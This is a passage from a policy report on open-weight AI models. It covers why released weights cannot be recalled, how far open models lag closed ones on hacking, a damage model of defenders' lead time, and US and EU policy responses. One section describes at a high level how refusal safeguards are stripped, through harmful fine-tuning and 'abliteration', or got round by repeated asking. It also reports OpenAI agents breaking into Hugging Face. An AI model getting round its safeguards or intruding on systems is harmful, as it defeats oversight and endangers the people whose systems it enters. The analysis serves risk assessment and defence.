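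Even a firm promise may come too late to keep some customers. Chavez recalls that the United States stopped deliberately weakening the civilian GPS signal in 2000 and later committed to satellites without that capability, but Europe still built its own system, Galileo. Lewis expects European and Asian customers to turn to suppliers they consider less erratic. He also thinks the order made open-weight models more attractive because no government can suddenly switch them off.

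## Open-weight release: what access rules cannot reach

The June order worked because every copy of Fable and Mythos ran on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June instead, people in many countries would have had their own copies by 12 June, and the Commerce Department could not have switched them off with a letter.

### Why nobody can undo a release

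*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that removing a published model from a hosting site changes little, because users can pass copies directly from one computer to another. Limiting who receives the weights doesn't help much either. In 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but the weights soon spread to the public.

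When users run an open-weight model themselves, the only developer safeguard left is the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, and anyone with the weights can remove it. They can train the model a little further on harmful questions paired with helpful answers. They can also use a method called abliteration, which involves finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and editing the weights to suppress it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which tested a leading Chinese open-weight model, warns that users who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards no matter how well those safeguards resist clever prompts.

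Often they don't need to. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes its tests of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. When the model refused a hacking task, the testers just asked again a few times.

### Who can still intervene

| Who can act | What they can do | Why it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Model-hosting sites | Stop further downloads | Copies survive elsewhere, as they did after Civitai's ban |
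| Companies that run open models for customers | Monitor and refuse users, since they know which model they are running | A refused user can try another company or download the weights |
| Cloud providers | Identify customers who rent enough chips for a large model | They cannot see which model runs or what it writes, and smaller models need no rented chips |
| Police and courts | Punish harmful use | They act after the harm and have to find the user first |

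Cloud providers have the most influence over the largest models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with some of Nvidia's most powerful chips, which few criminals own. But a given level of ability soon fits on cheaper hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a summary of the research group's findings, models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. jyn, a blogger who writes about software, thinks almost anyone with some savings can already keep GLM-5.3-flash, a model that is good at hacking, running day and night.

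Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips and rented computing are the obvious candidates, because by then it is too late to control the weights themselves.

### How far open models trail

The value of restricting a hosted model depends on how soon an open one can do the same things. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by four months on average, using its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model available, found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better, and counted the days between the two dates.

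This standard was generous to open models. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model scored higher in at least 5 percent of recalculations, each using a random sample of the test results. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. Epoch thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers do not always release their best models.

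UK AISI's July estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones covers only hacking. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. In longer simulated break-ins, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI treats the break-ins as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them, and the simulated networks had no defenders. The testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the results may slightly understate what those models can do. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

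Epoch's October estimate of the gap in hacking was six to seven months, based on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The gap may have widened since July, but Epoch's and UK AISI's figures can't confirm this because they come from different tests.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded six and seven times.

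Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued a month earlier that open models were already too close to Mythos for restrictions on it to matter. But the tests of Kimi K3 suggest that the best closed models still had a useful lead in July.

### What a few months are worth

Defenders can use such a lead to repair software before attackers get the same tools. In April 2026 Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs after gaining access to Claude Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase both to the model and to better techniques for steering models and filtering out their useless reports.

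Suppose a new hosted model can find 2,000 flaws in a widely used program. The program's maker repairs 400 a month, close to Mozilla's pace in April, and users install each month's repairs a month later. Attackers with the model would do $50 million of damage a month while all the flaws are open, and the damage falls in proportion as users install the repairs.

If the developer gives everyone the model at once, all the flaws remain open for two months, then 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent of them in the four months after that. The total damage is

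$50 million × (1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) = $200 million.

If the developer gives it only to defenders and an equally capable open model appears four months later, attackers miss the first four months:

$50 million × (0.4 + 0.2) = $30 million.

| Months before an open equivalent | Damage if users install repairs after one month | Damage if they take three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 million | $300 million |
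| 2 | $100 million | $200 million |
| 4 | $30 million | $100 million |
| 7 | $0 | $10 million |

The restriction therefore prevents most of the damage even though it lasts only a few months. If defenders made no repairs in that time, the restriction would just postpone the attacks. The real gain would be smaller, because the easiest flaws are found first, programmers keep adding new ones, and some attackers will get access to the restricted model.

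Defenders have to use the lead time to search their own code, release fixes quickly and make them install automatically. They also have to replace or isolate machines that no longer receive updates. Small organisations need access to the tools too. jyn praises Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak for helping defenders before the capability became open, but notes that the companies now sell both as products. A government that restricts a model could pay for hospitals and volunteer-run software projects to use it. It should also avoid interrupting defenders' work. The June order kept Mythos from American partners for two weeks, more than a tenth of a four-month lead, and from foreign partners for longer.

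### Marginal risk in six steps

Even a capable open model may add little danger if criminals already have other ways to do the same thing. Kapoor and colleagues call the added danger marginal risk and propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
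4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with existing tools or a hosted release.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applied its risk framework to seven studies of misuse and found gaps in six of the analyses. It also judged that open models added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images, but little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws. Both judgments date from February 2024, so anyone using the framework now has to repeat the assessments with newer evidence.

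### A cyber case: attacking before users update

When programmers repair a flaw in Firefox, anyone can read the changed code, sometimes before the update reaches users. An attacker can work out the flaw from the repair and break into computers that do not have the update yet. Attackers did this before AI, but few people had the skill. The main existing defences are speed and secrecy. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships a repair, though this does not hide the code.

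Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes that were public but not yet shipped into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would need only one click from the victim. Closed models can do similar work. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview built attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes and 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. But Anthropic chooses who may use Mythos and can ban accounts, while nobody monitors a private copy of an open-weight model. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of CAISI's ten tests of writing attack code.

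Open release therefore adds a real risk in this case, mainly to people who have not yet received or installed the latest update. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and that better models would not greatly change the balance. Defenders still have better tools, but these do not protect a computer whose user is waiting for an update. Software makers could reduce the risk by releasing the update as soon as they publish the changed code. The largest uncertainty is how often criminals use this method, which Epoch's experiment does not show.

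### A biological case: help with a pathogen

The threat here is a small group with some scientific training that wants to produce a dangerous pathogen. Much of the relevant information is already public, and the group would also need materials and laboratory skill. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet alone. Existing defences include screening by laboratories that make custom DNA.

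Newer models make those studies less reassuring. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models now outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Help with failed experiments could matter more than facts because it partly replaces skill. In July 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested.

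CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate, and even someone with correct answers would still have much to do before they had a working weapon. To measure the added risk, researchers would have to compare people doing similar but harmless laboratory work with and without an open model. Defenders could extend DNA screening to every supplier, but they cannot fix weaknesses in human immunity as quickly as they can patch a browser. The evidence that open models add to biological risk is therefore weaker than the evidence for hacking, but the possible harm is much greater.

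The framework does not settle whether a developer should release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out unforeseen dangers and the benefits of openness. It is also awkward to apply to a series of releases, because once one developer has published a dangerous model, the next can truthfully claim that an equally dangerous one adds almost no risk.

### What openness offers

Some research, including work on how models function internally, requires the weights. UK AISI uses open models for some of its own safety research. Scientists also need the weights to repeat old experiments after a company has retired the hosted model they used. A developer could give researchers private access to its weights, but it would then choose who studies its product. Tracing a model's biases to their source requires the training data as well as the weights.

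Open models strengthen competition because many companies can run the same one and have to compete on price. They do less for competition in the chip market, which Kapoor and colleagues expect to remain highly concentrated. Businesses can adapt an open model to their own work and decide what it should refuse. If they make different changes, a single fault is less likely to affect every product.

A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own computers and keep its records there, which is a clear advantage for privacy. No supplier or government can withdraw the model, so a French hospital that had built a service on one would not have lost it in June. But the hospital would have to maintain the model itself and deal with any faults the developer discovers later.

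*Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that openness also makes it harder for a government to interfere with access to information. Rules that require notice and allow appeals could reduce the risk of such interference for hosted models, but a user with a private copy doesn't have to trust the government to follow them.

### Hugging Face, Meta and their critics

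Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can also stop millions of others. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated. He says developers should not publish dangerous capabilities, because ransomware gangs can change their methods in a week, while hospitals need longer to change theirs.

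Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models, so it has an interest in openness. Delangue is right that defenders can copy a good tool cheaply, but each organisation still has to install and operate it. In the example of the 2,000 flaws, slow installation more than tripled the damage that remained after a four-month lead. Papadatos's objection is strongest for organisations that change their systems slowly.

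In July, Meta joined Nvidia, Microsoft and 22 others in signing a letter defending open-weight AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft rents them computing power. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and can afford to give models away, which makes it harder for rivals to charge for theirs. But Meta does not release the weights of all its models, and Epoch lists Muse Spark as available only through an API.

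The signatories were responding to reports that US officials might ban Chinese open models. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive says his company has never supported such a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" (Amodei, 2026). He worries more about authoritarian governments building the most powerful models, whether or not they publish them. Some critics accused Anthropic, which sells closed models, of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei's position would still allow restrictions on the most capable open models, which are the most likely to compete with Anthropic's own.

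### How European law treats open models

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of general-purpose models from some duties if they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence. They do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3 percent below the Act's threshold of 10^25. The estimate is too close to the threshold to establish that the model falls below it, but it shows how a leading open model could keep the exemption. The European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, and it will probably have to do so if efficient training keeps capable models under the threshold.

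Some of the duties on providers of models with systemic risk make little sense once the weights are public. A provider cannot protect weights from theft when anyone can download them, and it learns of a serious incident only if someone tells it. Even if the Commission had the model withdrawn from the market, private copies would keep running. The duty to test a model and reduce its risks is much more useful, as long as the provider fulfils it before release.

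In the United States, developers of open models can be exempt from most duties in California's SB 53, and from those in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, if their annual revenue is below $500 million. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022, so it could pass the threshold in a few years, but a company can publish a dangerous model long before its revenue reaches that level.

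### American policy after the 2024 report

In a 2023 order, President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study open models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published the resulting report in July 2024. The agency advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time but to monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

No federal law imposes a general ban on publishing model weights, and such a ban would have to overcome the free-speech objections that apply to computer code. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for testing new models does not yet cover open ones. American policy has instead focused on American organisations' use of Chinese models.

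In July U.S. officials considered limits on government purchases and official security warnings, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). In 2025 the Commerce Department had examined adding Chinese developers to its Entity List. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October 2026 the department had not listed any of the open-weight developers over claims that they copied American models. In November officials discussed requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the idea had much support, according to the Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

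The most restrictive recent proposal came in a report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China released on 20 November. The committees' Republican chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* notes that a Homeland Security order already excludes DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies.

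Government purchasing rules might reduce the risk of espionage or of dependence on a foreign supplier. They would do almost nothing to prevent misuse, because they do not apply to criminals such as ransomware gangs.

Congress is also trying to increase the supply of American open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote them and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls for making safer American open models a national priority. Better alternatives could attract many lawful users, but a criminal could still choose the most dangerous model available.

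### Staged release, withholding and resistant training

Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August because it judged the model very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected security partners controlled access first and delayed publishing the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would use the delay to test and strengthen its controls.

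In the example above, a two-week delay would prevent only $25 million of the $200 million in damage. Defenders would repair about 200 of the 2,000 flaws before the release, but users would not yet have installed any of those repairs. A four-month delay would prevent $170 million, though a developer that waits that long may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, suggests rewarding American developers for openness. They would publish capable models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation, in return for antitrust protection when they cooperate on security. The schedule would help businesses plan, but it could also pressure evaluators to approve a model by the promised date. The authors admit that few models may be both safe enough to publish and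 good enough to compete with Chinese ones.

Withholding only the most dangerous models would preserve most benefits of openness. Doing so requires testing models before publication, which governments can do quickly. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. British and American testers released their results on the 23rd. But a former State Department official recalls in Just Security that although CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, the results were then held up in the Commerce Department for months.

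Testing does not give anyone the power to stop a release. The testers reported that K3's safeguards had not prevented it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot published the weights anyway, as TechInformed confirmed. American law could restrain American developers, but the leading open models are Chinese. An effective rule would need China's agreement, at least for the few models that would give many people a new and dangerous ability.

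Developers can also try to make safeguards harder to remove. UK AISI says that users with the weights can often easily reverse training that teaches a model to refuse. A more promising method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model can provide less harmful information. Someone could restore the missing knowledge with further training, but would first have to find the material and understand enough to select it. Filtering the data suits biology better than hacking, because attacking software takes largely the same knowledge as repairing it.

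### Do rules on hosted models push users towards open ones?

American companies seem to adopt Chinese open models mainly for reasons other than avoiding identity checks. The House committees, which examined Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere, attribute adoption to cost, customisation and performance close to the frontier. UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on hacking tasks that both models always solved. For a company with 10,000 such tasks, the difference is more than $120,000, so an identity check costing a few dollars would hardly affect its choice.

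Refusals and sudden suspensions burden users more than identity checks do. A security team that cannot get an answer from a hosted model has a strong reason to try an open one, even if it costs more to run. But businesses that switch to open models do not always escape oversight. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its Chinese models only through approved American service providers. Those providers could still monitor or refuse a customer.

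Evidence about criminals is scarcer. The group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude in 2025 even though open models were available, so some attackers will risk detection to get a better tool. Open models have improved greatly since then, and an attacker might choose differently today.

The June suspension could help researchers measure how many users switch to open models. Companies that host these models could compare their traffic before, during and after the 18 days without Fable, and see how many new customers stayed. They would have to account for Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order, which could also have attracted users.
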